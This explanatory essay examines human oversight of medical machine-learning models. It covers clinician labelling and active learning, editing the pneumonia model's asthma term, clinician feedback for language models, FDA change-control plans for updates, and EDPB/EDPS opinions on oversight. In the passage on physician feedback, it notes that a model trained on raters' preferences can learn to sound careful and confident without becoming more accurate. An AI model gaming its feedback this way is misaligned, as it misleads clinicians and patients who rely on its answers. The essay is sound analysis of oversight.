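The rule selects cases only by the model's uncertainty, so it tends to pass over cases in which the model is confident and wrong. Suppose intensivists have time to label 100 of 1,000 past patients as ready or not ready for discharge. Forty of the patients have a muscle disease that was absent from the first training set. Their oxygen levels and heart rates look normal, so the model gives each a 98 per cent chance of being ready, though an intensivist would judge most of them not ready. With an entropy of 0.14, they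 rank below every patient whose probability lies between 2 and 98 per cent. If at least 100 patients fall in that range, the intensivists won't see any of the forty in this round, and the retrained model may be just as confident about them in the next.

A random sample of 100 would include four of the forty on average, with only about a 1 per cent chance of including none. Developers can therefore reserve part of the labelling budget for random cases, or for cases unlike any the model has seen. Clinicians can also name kinds of patient that the model is likely to get wrong, but developers have to ask them for more than labels.

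Researchers also judge active learning against random selection, which is a strong baseline. The title of a paper on three-dimensional scans, *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026), suggests that earlier methods often failed to beat it. *nnActive* (2025) provides a framework for evaluating active learning on such scans. For pathology, *Slide-Level Active Learning Reduces Annotation Burden in H&E images* (2026) reports a saving in annotation work. Such a saving frees clinicians' time, but it doesn't show that their judgement improved the model more than the same number of randomly chosen labels would have.

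### Whether clinicians' involvement improves the model

Many medical papers assume that human involvement helps. Olawade and colleagues conclude that it improves accuracy and safety, but their review did not combine the results of the studies statistically. *The Effect of Data Leakage and Feature Selection on Machine Learning Performance* describes a model for early Parkinson's disease in which clinical expertise determined the measurements, on the grounds that an automatic procedure might pick ones that a doctor would not yet have when making the decision. This is a good reason to consult clinicians, but it does not show how much consulting them helps.

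*Clinician-driven automated data preprocessing in nuclear medicine AI environments* reports an experiment in which experts could tell the software which measurements to keep when it prepared the data. Balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across the classes, rose by 3 per cent for a lymphoma and by up to 18 per cent for glioma, a type of brain tumour. However, earlier studies of the same patients had already identified the important measurements, and the researchers deliberately included these. The experiment therefore shows that the software can use good instructions, but not that clinicians would have given equally good ones for a disease that nobody had yet modelled.

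The Glasgow study is evidence to the contrary, since adding consultants to the vote made the model worse. The care management case is stronger evidence that a human decision before training can matter a great deal, but in that case economists and doctors with access to unusually rich data found the better target. Nobody has shown that an ordinary panel of clinicians would have spotted the problem with using cost as the target.

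The evidence is thin partly because developers seldom ask clinicians for anything except labels. *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease*, a systematic review, found that clinicians' involvement often stopped once they had labelled the images, and that only two studies had built clinical knowledge into the model's design. A company could learn more by training its model twice on the same records, with and without the clinicians' choices, and testing both versions at a hospital that took no part in developing them. It would have to judge them by an outcome that matters to patients, because judging them by cost would favour the model that overlooked sick Black patients.

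## Human correction of a model and of its later updates

A model can learn something dangerous even from a sensible target and accurate labels. In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Death was a reasonable target, and hospitals record it reliably. But one model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others.

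### The asthma case

Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was highly effective. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept them alive.

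The researchers noticed the problem only because one of their methods produced rules that people could read. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted measurements, had an AUC of 0.77. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected this by retraining without asthmatic patients or by removing asthma from the data, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers therefore decided to use logistic regression on patients, despite its lower accuracy.

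Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent had died. They used a generalised additive model, which has this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j)

Here y is the outcome, and E[y] is its expected value, in this case the probability of death. The function g converts that probability into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline, and each x_j is one of the 46 things recorded about the patient, such as age or temperature. Each f_j is a curve learned from the data that gives the number of points a value of x_j adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk. For instance, the age curve subtracts 0.27 points for patients under 50, adds nothing at 70 and adds 0.35 at 86.

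Some measurements matter more in combination, so the researchers added a second sum for pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each pair can be drawn as a heat map. The finished model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, few enough for a doctor to look through them all. On these data, the model was readable without being less accurate. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than 0.846 for a random forest, which is much harder to read, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

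### Editing the asthma term

The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but this time the pattern was plain to see in a graph of its own. A clinician can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose an 86-year-old with asthma has a baseline of −2.2 points, 0.35 points for age and 0.65 for everything else except asthma, and that the model takes away 0.5 points for asthma. (The last two figures are invented.)

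| Asthma term | Points for asthma | Total points | Predicted risk of death (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | −0.5 | −1.7 | 15 |
| Deleted | 0 | −1.2 | 23 |
| Redrawn by a clinician | +0.5 | −0.7 | 33 |

If the hospital admits everyone with a risk above 20 per cent, either edit changes the decision. The other terms stay the same. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be less predictable, because the model could then assign part of the false protective effect to related terms such as wheezing.

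*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a later tool that lets people make such edits without programming. The user selects part of a curve, changes it and immediately sees the effect on accuracy. The tool's developers edited a pneumonia model to give patients with asthma an average risk, which they call a conservative edit because the true risk may be higher. They also smoothed a sudden rise in risk between the ages of 81 and 87, and accuracy fell by only 0.0004.

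Such figures can't show whether an edit is right, because the test patients came from hospitals that treated asthma in the same way, so the uncorrected model will look accurate on them too. What clinicians know about the treatment these patients received is what justifies the edit. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected the same cause, but wanted to investigate before changing either term.

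*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests another remedy, adding a missing measurement closely related to asthma and retraining. With data on how intensively each patient had been treated, for example, the model could probably learn that asthma itself raises the risk. But a doctor deciding whether to admit someone doesn't yet know what treatment the patient will get. She would have to use the model to predict the risk under ordinary care, and the records may contain few asthmatic patients who received only that.

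A readable model can still be too large for anyone to check in full. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts hospital readmissions, has 4,456 terms, so the researchers showed only those that mattered most for a given patient. Experts' changes can also make a model worse. When the researchers replaced continuous measurements such as age with ranges that medical experts had chosen, the pneumonia model's AUC fell by about 0.01.

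### Why deep networks are harder to correct

In an additive model, asthma affects the prediction only through its own term and any pairwise terms that include it. A deep network combines its inputs in one layer, then combines the results again in the next. For example, a single unit might output max(0, a − s), where a is 2 for an old patient and 0 for a young one, and s is 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 otherwise. Asthma halves the output for the old patient and makes no difference for the young one. A network can contain millions of such units, and the effect of asthma depends on all of them together, so it can't be corrected by redrawing a single curve.

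The inputs to a model that reads scans are pixels, so developers have no "asthma" input to remove. The same pixel may show lung in one patient and a metal marker in another. The pneumonia model that Price describes had learned features of the hospital's surroundings, but it had no "hospital" term that a radiologist could delete. Developers therefore usually correct a network by changing its training.

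### Training with corrected explanations

One way to do this is to have an expert mark the parts of each image that should not affect the answer. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the parameters small, the loss is:

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)²

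The first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers. y_nk is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the probability that the model gives to that class. In the second part, x_nd is pixel d of image n, and A_nd is 1 if the expert marked that pixel as irrelevant. The derivative measures how much the model's output would shift if the pixel changed slightly. λ sets the size of the penalty for relying on marked pixels.

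Suppose a skin cancer model can rely on either a ruler in the photograph or the lesion itself. It gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 if it relies on the ruler, but only 0.8 if it relies on the lesion. The first part of the loss is 0.105 for the ruler and 0.223 for the lesion, so ordinary training favours the ruler. Now suppose an expert marks the ruler, and λ is 0.1. If a ruler pixel has a weight of 3 in the version that relies on the ruler and 0.3 in the version that relies on the lesion, the penalties are 0.576 and 0.003. The total losses are 0.68 and 0.23, so training now favours the lesion.

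Ross and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but not in the test images. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Interpretations Are Useful*. An ordinary network recognised about 60 per cent of the test digits, and a network trained with the penalty recognised 99 per cent.

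The grey squares suit the method because anyone can see and mark them. In another of Rieger's experiments, the colour of the whole digit indicated the answer, and the same penalty hardly helped. A scanner that leaves a faint texture across every image poses a similar problem, since a radiologist can't mark the texture without also marking the patient's anatomy. She also has to suspect a shortcut before she can mark it. The derivative measures only the effect of tiny changes to a pixel, so a model may pass this check and still depend on the marked region in other ways.

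### How clinicians shape language models

Developers of language models use clinicians' feedback in three main ways. The simplest is to have clinicians write good answers and train the model to make each word of those answers more probable. Clinicians can also compare answers. If a physician prefers answer A to answer B, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give A a higher score, usually with this formula:

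P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that the physician prefers A is 73 per cent. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Other methods train the language model on the pairs without a reward model. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. Adding training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did little for simple classification, but it improved clinical reasoning, summaries and triage.

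The third way is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by 262 physicians. The rubrics have 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. If a patient asks about a swollen calf after a long flight, a physician might give 10 points for advising a same-day examination, 5 for asking about breathlessness, 3 for plain language and −8 for suggesting massage, which could dislodge a clot. An answer that advises the examination in plain language but also suggests massage gets 5 of 18 possible points, or 28 per cent.

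Developers can use rubrics for training as well as for tests such as HealthBench. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical questions this way in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The model scored up to roughly 30 per cent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on a single overall grade for each answer. Language models wrote these rubrics with the help of reference answers, so clinicians had much less direct control over them than over HealthBench. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times. That is a large amount of human work, averaging about 2,300 times per physician, but it is tiny compared with the number of conversations the product will have.

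HealthBench also suggests that physicians may be becoming less able to improve models' answers. Physicians who could see answers from September 2024 models wrote better ones, but when they were shown answers from April 2025 models, their own were no better. This result depends on the rubrics and on GPT-4.1, the language model that applied them, so it doesn't prove that physicians can't improve the answers. But if physicians can no longer write better answers, developers need something else from them, such as judgements about which mistakes would be dangerous.

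This feedback can't catch some errors. A physician who rates an answer usually sees the text but not what led the model to produce it, so she might approve correct advice that rests on a pattern like the asthma one. She can't tell whether the advice would have helped, because most of these exercises have no patient to follow up. Physicians also disagree, as the Glasgow consultants did. Because training rewards whatever raters prefer, a model can learn to sound careful and confident without becoming more accurate. To find such errors, developers need evidence that doesn't depend on raters' impressions, such as confirmed diagnoses or patients' outcomes.

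### Who controls learning after release

A correction can be lost when someone retrains the model, so control over a model includes control over its updates. For instance, if a clinician redraws a term by hand and the company later retrains the model on similar records, the term will revert to its old pattern unless someone repeats the edit.

COCIR's *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021) classifies updates by who controls the learning. COCIR, the European trade association for makers of medical imaging equipment and health IT, argued that existing law was sufficient for medical AI. That position suited its members, but the classification is useful whether or not one accepts the argument.

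| Kind of change | Who controls the learning | COCIR's example |
|---|---|---|
| None after release ("locked") | The manufacturer | Screening for tuberculosis at airports |
| Continuous | The software, within limits set by the manufacturer | Adjusting a Parkinson's patient's medication as the disease progresses |
| In separate steps | The manufacturer, then a hospital that follows the manufacturer's protocol | Adding two blood measurements to a sepsis model |
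| Outside the manufacturer's limits | A hospital or another company, which takes on the manufacturer's legal duties | Retraining a general reader of laboratory tests to specialise in covid |

COCIR also distinguishes between having a human in the loop during clinical use and having one during learning, who decides which version of the model goes into use. Software that learns continuously may have an emergency stop even if nobody reviews what it has learned. A nurse could then stop a dangerous dose without knowing that an overnight update caused it.

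Locked software can change too. Staff at the airport could make the tuberculosis test more sensitive without changing the model, though this would also cause more false alarms. The invented company's new threshold for "fit to leave" was the same kind of change.

Continuous learning can also recreate the asthma problem. Suppose confused patients have a 20 per cent risk of dying on an ordinary ward, and a model flags everyone above 10 per cent for closer care. Closer care lowers their risk to 8 per cent. If the model learns from the new records without allowing for that care, it will estimate confused patients' risk at only 8 per cent. It will then stop flagging them, and their risk will return to 20 per cent. A person who reviews each update might notice that the model no longer flags these patients, but software that only checks whether predictions match recent outcomes would rate the change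 as an improvement.

This danger is mostly in the future, because manufacturers generally lock medical models once they are on the market, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI after release. But a locked model can become less accurate as patients and treatments change. *AEGIS* notes that this gradual decline is not a reportable event in the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse events. Someone therefore has to look for the decline, and someone must have permission to fix it.

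### Approving updates in advance

American manufacturers normally need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law allows the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a manufacturer should submit. The agency issued the current version in August 2025, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

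A predetermined change control plan has three parts. The first describes each planned change and states whether people or software will implement it. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, and it sets the results that the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If the new version fails a required test, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version. The manufacturer may test again if it judges for itself that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan.

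The FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer then decides whether each update meets it. The hospital doesn't have to approve anything, though the FDA wants users to be told about changes and how the device now performs. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may break the law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes the provider defined in advance don't require a new assessment.

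The FDA will also consider plans for updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how much these updates can change the software. Under such a plan, people control the limits and the tests, but no one has to review an update before it reaches patients.

### One update, step by step

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is an intensive care alarm that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so the ones below are invented.

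The original device has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning it detects 90 per cent of emergencies, and gives six false alarms per patient per day. The plan allows a new version if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity is no more than 3 percentage points below the original's. To meet the sensitivity condition, the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the new version's sensitivity must lie above 87 per cent. For simplicity, the test treats the original's 90 per cent as known exactly.

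The company collects new records, retrains the model and tests it on patients it has never seen. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. False alarms fall to four a day, a significant reduction. Of 1,000 emergencies, the new version detects 892, or 89.2 per cent. The lower end of the confidence interval is:

0.892 − 1.96 × √(0.892 × 0.108 / 1,000) = 0.873

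This is just above 87 per cent, so the update passes. If the company had tested only 500 emergencies and the device had detected the same share, the lower end would have been 86.5 per cent and the update would have failed. Because the update has passed, the company revises the device's labelling, tells hospitals what has changed and releases the new version without asking the FDA again.

The update could still harm some patients. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 emergencies were in patients with chronic lung disease, and the old version caught 90 of these but the new one caught only 80. The new version could reach a total of 892 by catching 812 of the other 900. The company would discover the loss only if it tested patients with lung disease separately, and it would have to hold back the update only if the plan set a minimum for them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will identify changes in performance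 in subgroups, but someone with clinical knowledge has to suggest which subgroups matter.

Small losses can also add up over several updates. If each version were compared only with the one before and its sensitivity had to stay within 3 percentage points, five updates that each lost 2 points could all pass, and sensitivity would fall from 90 to 80 per cent. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Under the same 3-point limit, the second update would fail the comparison with the original because the total loss would be 4 points.

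Other changes would fall outside the plan. In the FDA's example, the retrained alarm can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan included no way to test it. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different reference standard, the "correct answer" against which it judges the model. The plan covered the retraining, but the different standard requires a new submission, so a company can't make an update pass by redefining what counts as correct.

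### Plans in practice

At least one company has used such a plan to update a diagnostic product. Its software, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the company had to show that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients.

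Most devices have no such plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent, had one. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. Only 26 of the 168 public summaries gave patients' race or ethnicity, so a hospital often can't tell from the summary whether the developer tested a device on patients like its own.

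Language models make such plans harder to write. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and sets no rules. These devices can change when someone alters the underlying model, its instructions or the filters on its answers, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Many manufacturers build on another company's model and know little about how it was trained. The FDA is considering testing such devices somewhat as medical schools test clinicians, first on knowledge and safety and then in realistic conditions.

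Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a consultancy's analysis, says that a manufacturer would repeat a device's original tests after modifying it, and that the FDA asks specifically about updates to models supplied by other companies. A manufacturer can run those tests only if it knows the underlying model has changed. It could ask its supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of any replacement. Otherwise, the supplier could change how the device behaves without the manufacturer, the hospital or the FDA knowing.

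## What the EDPB and EDPS said about human control in 2021 and since

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and the next day asked the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, for their views. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), adopted on 18 June, was non-binding advice to the legislators. Its most far-reaching demand was a general ban on using AI to recognise people's faces, gait or voices in public places. Only a few of its 82 numbered paragraphs mention human control, and neither the executive summary nor the conclusion mentions human oversight. But one sentence in paragraph 59 can be read as a request for people to oversee how a model learns.

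### Correlations, causes and the primacy of humans

In paragraph 3, the EDPB and EDPS expect AI to make many more predictions possible, because machines find correlations that people cannot see. They also expect AI to "erode our capability to give a causal interpretation to outcomes". If nobody can tell why a system produced a result, it is harder to control the system or decide who should answer for it. They conclude that AI will severely challenge human control, along with transparency, accountability and liability.

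The asthma case fits this argument well. The researchers knew what caused a real correlation, so they recognised that it was dangerous. An admitting doctor who saw only a low risk percentage might not have known that asthma had lowered it.

But people can control some things without understanding the causes. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a hospital can test whether a model helps patients without explaining every correlation in it. Causal knowledge matters most when conditions change, because without it the hospital has no good way to predict what the model will do once doctors treat patients differently.

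In paragraph 5, the two bodies warn that leaving decisions to machines puts people's rights at risk and might harm whole groups. They want to reconcile economic growth with "the centrality and primacy of humans", a goal they call very ambitious but necessary. They don't explain what primacy requires in practice, so a hospital could claim to respect it by having a doctor sign every discharge, or by having its board decide once a year whether to keep using the software.

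### Paragraph 7 and the right it protects

Article 14 of the Commission's draft covered human oversight of systems in use. In paragraph 7 of their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS welcome the article but add that real human centrality needs "highly qualified human oversight" and lawful processing of personal data. They say the purpose is to protect people's right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing.

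That right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It covers decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Even then, the decision can use health data only if she has given explicit consent or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. According to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but the United Kingdom has replaced it in its own version of the GDPR.

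The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, explains how to apply the article in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). It interprets the article as a prohibition that protects people even if they never invoke it. It says that decisions about access to health services could be significant enough to meet the article's threshold.

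Under the guidelines, adding a nominal human overseer also does not avoid the prohibition. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the overseer routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

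Meszaros, Minari and Huys (2022), in *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services*, apply this test to hospitals. A decision on whether a covid patient can go home is solely automated if an AI system makes it alone, but not if the system only supports the professionals who decide. They add that a clinician must do more than give routine approval, but that how much more was still debated.

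In the invented intensive care unit, the software would clearly be making solely automated decisions if it moved patients at noon without anyone looking at the list, or if a doctor approved the list in seconds without opening a record. A doctor who examines each patient and sometimes keeps one back would clearly be making the decisions herself. The night doctor in April is harder to classify, because she had the authority but was short of time and unaware of the new threshold. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party sets no minimum time or rate of disagreement that would settle her case, but it tells organisations to record how much humans are involved, and at what stage, when they assess the risks to people's data.

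Article 22 protects the person a decision affects. A company that trains a model on old patient records makes no decision about those patients. Even the SCHUFA judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated some credit scores as decisions, concerns scores for particular people. Paragraph 7 is therefore mainly about use. It does mention systems "based on the processing of personal data" separately from systems that process such data to do their task. The quoted phrase could include models trained on patients' records, but the stated purpose is the same for both kinds of system.

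The guidelines also cover earlier stages. The Working Party divides profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, into collecting data, finding correlations and applying them to someone, and says organisations must comply with the GDPR at every stage. It wants them to check their datasets for bias, test during both design and use, and feed the results back into the design. It also suggests audits, including independent ones where decisions have a high impact. So by 2018 the authorities already expected people to check how an algorithm was built. But they presented these checks as safeguards for automated decisions and did not describe a separate duty to oversee training.

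### Patients' rights over training data

In paragraph 58, the EDPB and EDPS say that "self-learning machines" can protect personal data only if their designers build the protection in. People must be able to exercise their rights under Article 22 immediately, and the system must allow data to be corrected and deleted from the start, whatever its technical design.

A trained model is harder to correct than a database. Suppose a patient discovers that her hospital wrongly recorded a readmission, and that the discharge model was trained on this record. The hospital can correct the record in a minute, but the model's parameters already reflect the error and will change only when the company retrains it. One error among 10,000 patients hardly changes any prediction, so the company has little reason to retrain the model for her. The EDPB and EDPS do not say whether it must. The company would at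 least have to track which records each version was trained on, and it has to arrange this before training starts.

In paragraph 60, the EDPB and EDPS say organisations should always tell people when their data is used for training or prediction, and explain the legal basis for that use and the system's general logic and scope. They say people should also always be able to restrict the use of their data or have it erased.

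The word "always" goes further than the GDPR. Meszaros and colleagues explain that the GDPR allows exceptions for scientific research, including to the rights of access, correction and erasure, if exercising these rights would seriously impair the research. The GDPR's description of research includes technological development and privately funded work, so a company that trains a discharge model might claim the exceptions. The EDPS warned in 2020 that companies could interpret the research rules as permission to keep data indefinitely and deny people information.

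These rights give patients some control over training, but not the kind that would make a model safer. A patient may be able to have her record removed, but she has no way of knowing that the company chose a poor training target, and removing her record would not correct that choice.

### What "such processes" refers to

In paragraph 59, the EDPB and EDPS state that using personal data for "AI systems learning" may create "biased decision-making patterns at the core of the AI system". They therefore call for safeguards, in particular "a qualified human oversight in such processes", to protect people's rights and avoid negative effects on individuals. They add that authorities should be able to propose guidelines for assessing bias and supporting human oversight.

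"Such processes" in paragraph 59 could mean the processes by which a system learns or the decision-making that results. If the phrase refers to learning, someone qualified should examine the discharge model's target, labels and excluded patients while the company can still change them. If it refers to decisions, a qualified doctor should check the discharges, but the paragraph does not call for anyone to oversee the training.

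The wording favours reading the paragraph as being about the learning stage. The first sentence names only one activity, the use of personal data for learning, and in data protection law any use of personal data is "processing". The patterns result from that activity and are not themselves a process. The word "Thus" also presents the request for oversight as a response to bias that arises during learning. The paragraphs on either side are partly about the same stage, since one contains a request for rights from the very beginning and the other starts with notice of training.

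There are also reasons to read "processes" as referring to decisions. "Decision-making patterns" easily suggests the more common phrase "decision-making processes", and "processes" is plural although the paragraph describes only one kind of learning. The only other paragraph to mention human oversight is paragraph 7, where it protects people from automated decisions. The two bodies write "AI training" in paragraph 60, so they could have used the same words here if they meant training. A weak further argument is that harm to individuals usually comes when somebody acts on an output, but a check made during training can also prevent that harm, even if it would occur years later.

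On balance, the phrase is better read as referring to learning. A reader who takes it to mean only decisions has to supply a noun that the paragraph doesn't contain. The EDPB and EDPS may well have meant both, since nothing they wrote excludes oversight of the decisions that follow.

Two words are still a weak basis for a policy. The opinion is loosely drafted in places. Paragraph 60, for example, cites Article 16 of the GDPR for the right to erasure, which is in Article 17. The EDPB and EDPS also did not propose extending Article 14 of the proposed AI Act to training. They probably did want qualified people to oversee learning from personal data, but they said so only once, in passing.

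### Who oversees, with what powers, and when

The opinion does not define "qualified" or "highly qualified", or say what expertise the overseer needs. An intensivist can judge whether readmission within seven days is a sensible target, but may not notice that excluding certain patients has distorted the model. A statistician may notice the distortion but be unable to judge the target. Neither is likely to know whether the company may lawfully use the records. The opinion also does not say whether the overseer may work for the company that is training the model.

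The powers of a person overseeing training are also unclear. She might be able to reject a target, demand more data or stop a release, or she might only give advice. Under the Working Party's test, a person overseeing decisions needs the authority and competence to change them. This suggests by analogy that a person overseeing training should be able to change the target, the labels or the data, though the authorities have not drawn that analogy themselves.

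The EDPB and EDPS are more specific about outside checks. They ask that an independent body generally assess high-risk systems before they reach the market (paragraph 37). They also support a new assessment after significant changes, but find it unclear what counts as significant (paragraphs 38 and 39). For high-risk systems already on the market, they prefer a low threshold that covers any change that may affect compliance. Under such a rule, the invented company might have needed a new assessment before it raised the level of risk for "fit to leave".

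In paragraph 59, the EDPB and EDPS do not specify when during learning oversight should happen. Paragraph 72 is clearer about timing, but it concerns systems in use. There the two bodies want the Act to promote ways of telling users a system's state at any time and warning them early of harmful outcomes. People whose rights are at risk could then react or have the decision corrected. In the Commission's draft, the "user" was the organisation now called the deployer. A hospital would therefore receive the warning about a discharge, but the two bodies do not say who should tell the patient.

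Early warnings also work only for detectable errors. A warning based on the model's uncertainty would not have flagged the forty patients with a muscle disease, because that uncertainty was low for them. To prevent these errors, someone had to notice that the disease was missing from the training data.

### How little of the opinion concerns medicine

The opinion is about AI in general. Health first appears in paragraph 1, as one of several areas in which AI could help. A footnote quotes the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which had identified pitfalls in using AI for medical diagnosis, among other things.

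In paragraph 19, the EDPB and EDPS said that the draft Act's list of high-risk systems left out some risky uses, including AI for assessing medical treatments, for health research and for setting insurance premiums. They wanted the Act's stricter duties to cover more of these uses, though the draft already covered many medical devices through existing product law. In paragraph 35 they called for a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, except for well-specified health or research purposes, such as for patients whose care depends on recognising emotions. In paragraph 77 they objected that the draft's exceptions were too broad, because they let authorities waive the usual assessment for reasons such as protecting life and health.

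None of these passages is about how a company should train a clinical algorithm. Paragraph 59 applies to medicine only by inference, in that if it covers any system that learns from personal data, it covers models that learn from patients' records, which are personal data. This inference is fair, but properly anonymised records are not personal data, so the paragraph would not cover a model trained only on them. It also would not cover the engineer who raised the discharge threshold, because he changed a setting and trained nothing. The two bodies never mention clinicians, so they did not ask for clinicians to oversee training.

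### The 2025 focus on systems in use

In September 2025 the EDPS, without the EDPB, published its briefing on human oversight. The EDPS acknowledges that people can oversee a system at different stages, including before anyone uses it. The briefing concentrates on real-time oversight because the EDPS considers it potentially the "most consequential", since a person can still step in before an output takes effect.

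This changes the emphasis but does not reverse the earlier position. The briefing comes from the EDPS alone and expressly offers no legal interpretation, and paragraph 72 had already called for early warnings in 2021. The EDPS also says that organisations must secure compliance with fundamental rights from the earliest stages of design, and that people affected by a system should have a say in its design. In a footnote, it quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who argues that oversight must also take place "at the upstream level" because designers make normative and political choices when they turn legal rules into code.

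The EDPS offers no evidence that real-time oversight does more good than earlier control. It correctly says that the person at the bedside has the last chance to protect a particular patient, but that may not be the most effective chance. In the American care management programme, a new training target could do far more for sick Black patients than the doctors' choices did. One programme can't settle the question for all of medicine, but it is better evidence than the briefing gives for ranking real-time oversight above earlier control.

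The briefing's examples include IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments to cancer doctors. According to the EDPS, some of its recommendations were unsafe or wrong, especially for rare cancers and unusual patients that its training had not covered well enough. The provider relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to do so. The EDPS concludes that human oversight alone cannot make up for inherent flaws, and recommends institutional review as well, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment.

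In the briefing, the EDPS also develops the idea behind the token-gesture rule. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the deployer to presume that the process is automated and oversee it accordingly. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who used software to estimate the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the software. The EDPS does not classify all such tools as automated decision-making. But if doctors at a hospital almost always accepted the software's discharge percentage, a hospital following this advice would oversee the software as if it discharged the patients itself.

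### Sensitive data and staff knowledge in 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act. The EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January, addresses permission to use sensitive data, which anyone looking for bias in a model needs. It does not discuss how people should oversee AI systems.

The GDPR in principle prohibits processing special categories of data, which include ethnicity and health. But nobody can check whether a discharge model works worse for an ethnic minority without knowing which patients belong to that minority. The AI Act of 2024 therefore allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The Commission proposed extending this permission to deployers and to all AI systems and models, and relaxing the requirement from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

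The EDPB and EDPS supported the extension in principle. They accepted that using sensitive data creates risks for the people concerned, but noted that uncorrected bias may put many more people at risk once a system is on the market. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the permission to cases where the bias could have sufficiently serious effects. They also asked the legislators to restore the strict test for everyone and give examples of when using such data would be justified.

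The extension to deployers could let a hospital check a model for bias on its own minority patients instead of relying on the company's figures. Under the looser test, the hospital might only have to show that data on ethnicity would help. The strict test would presumably also require it to show that it could not find the bias with less data or less sensitive data.

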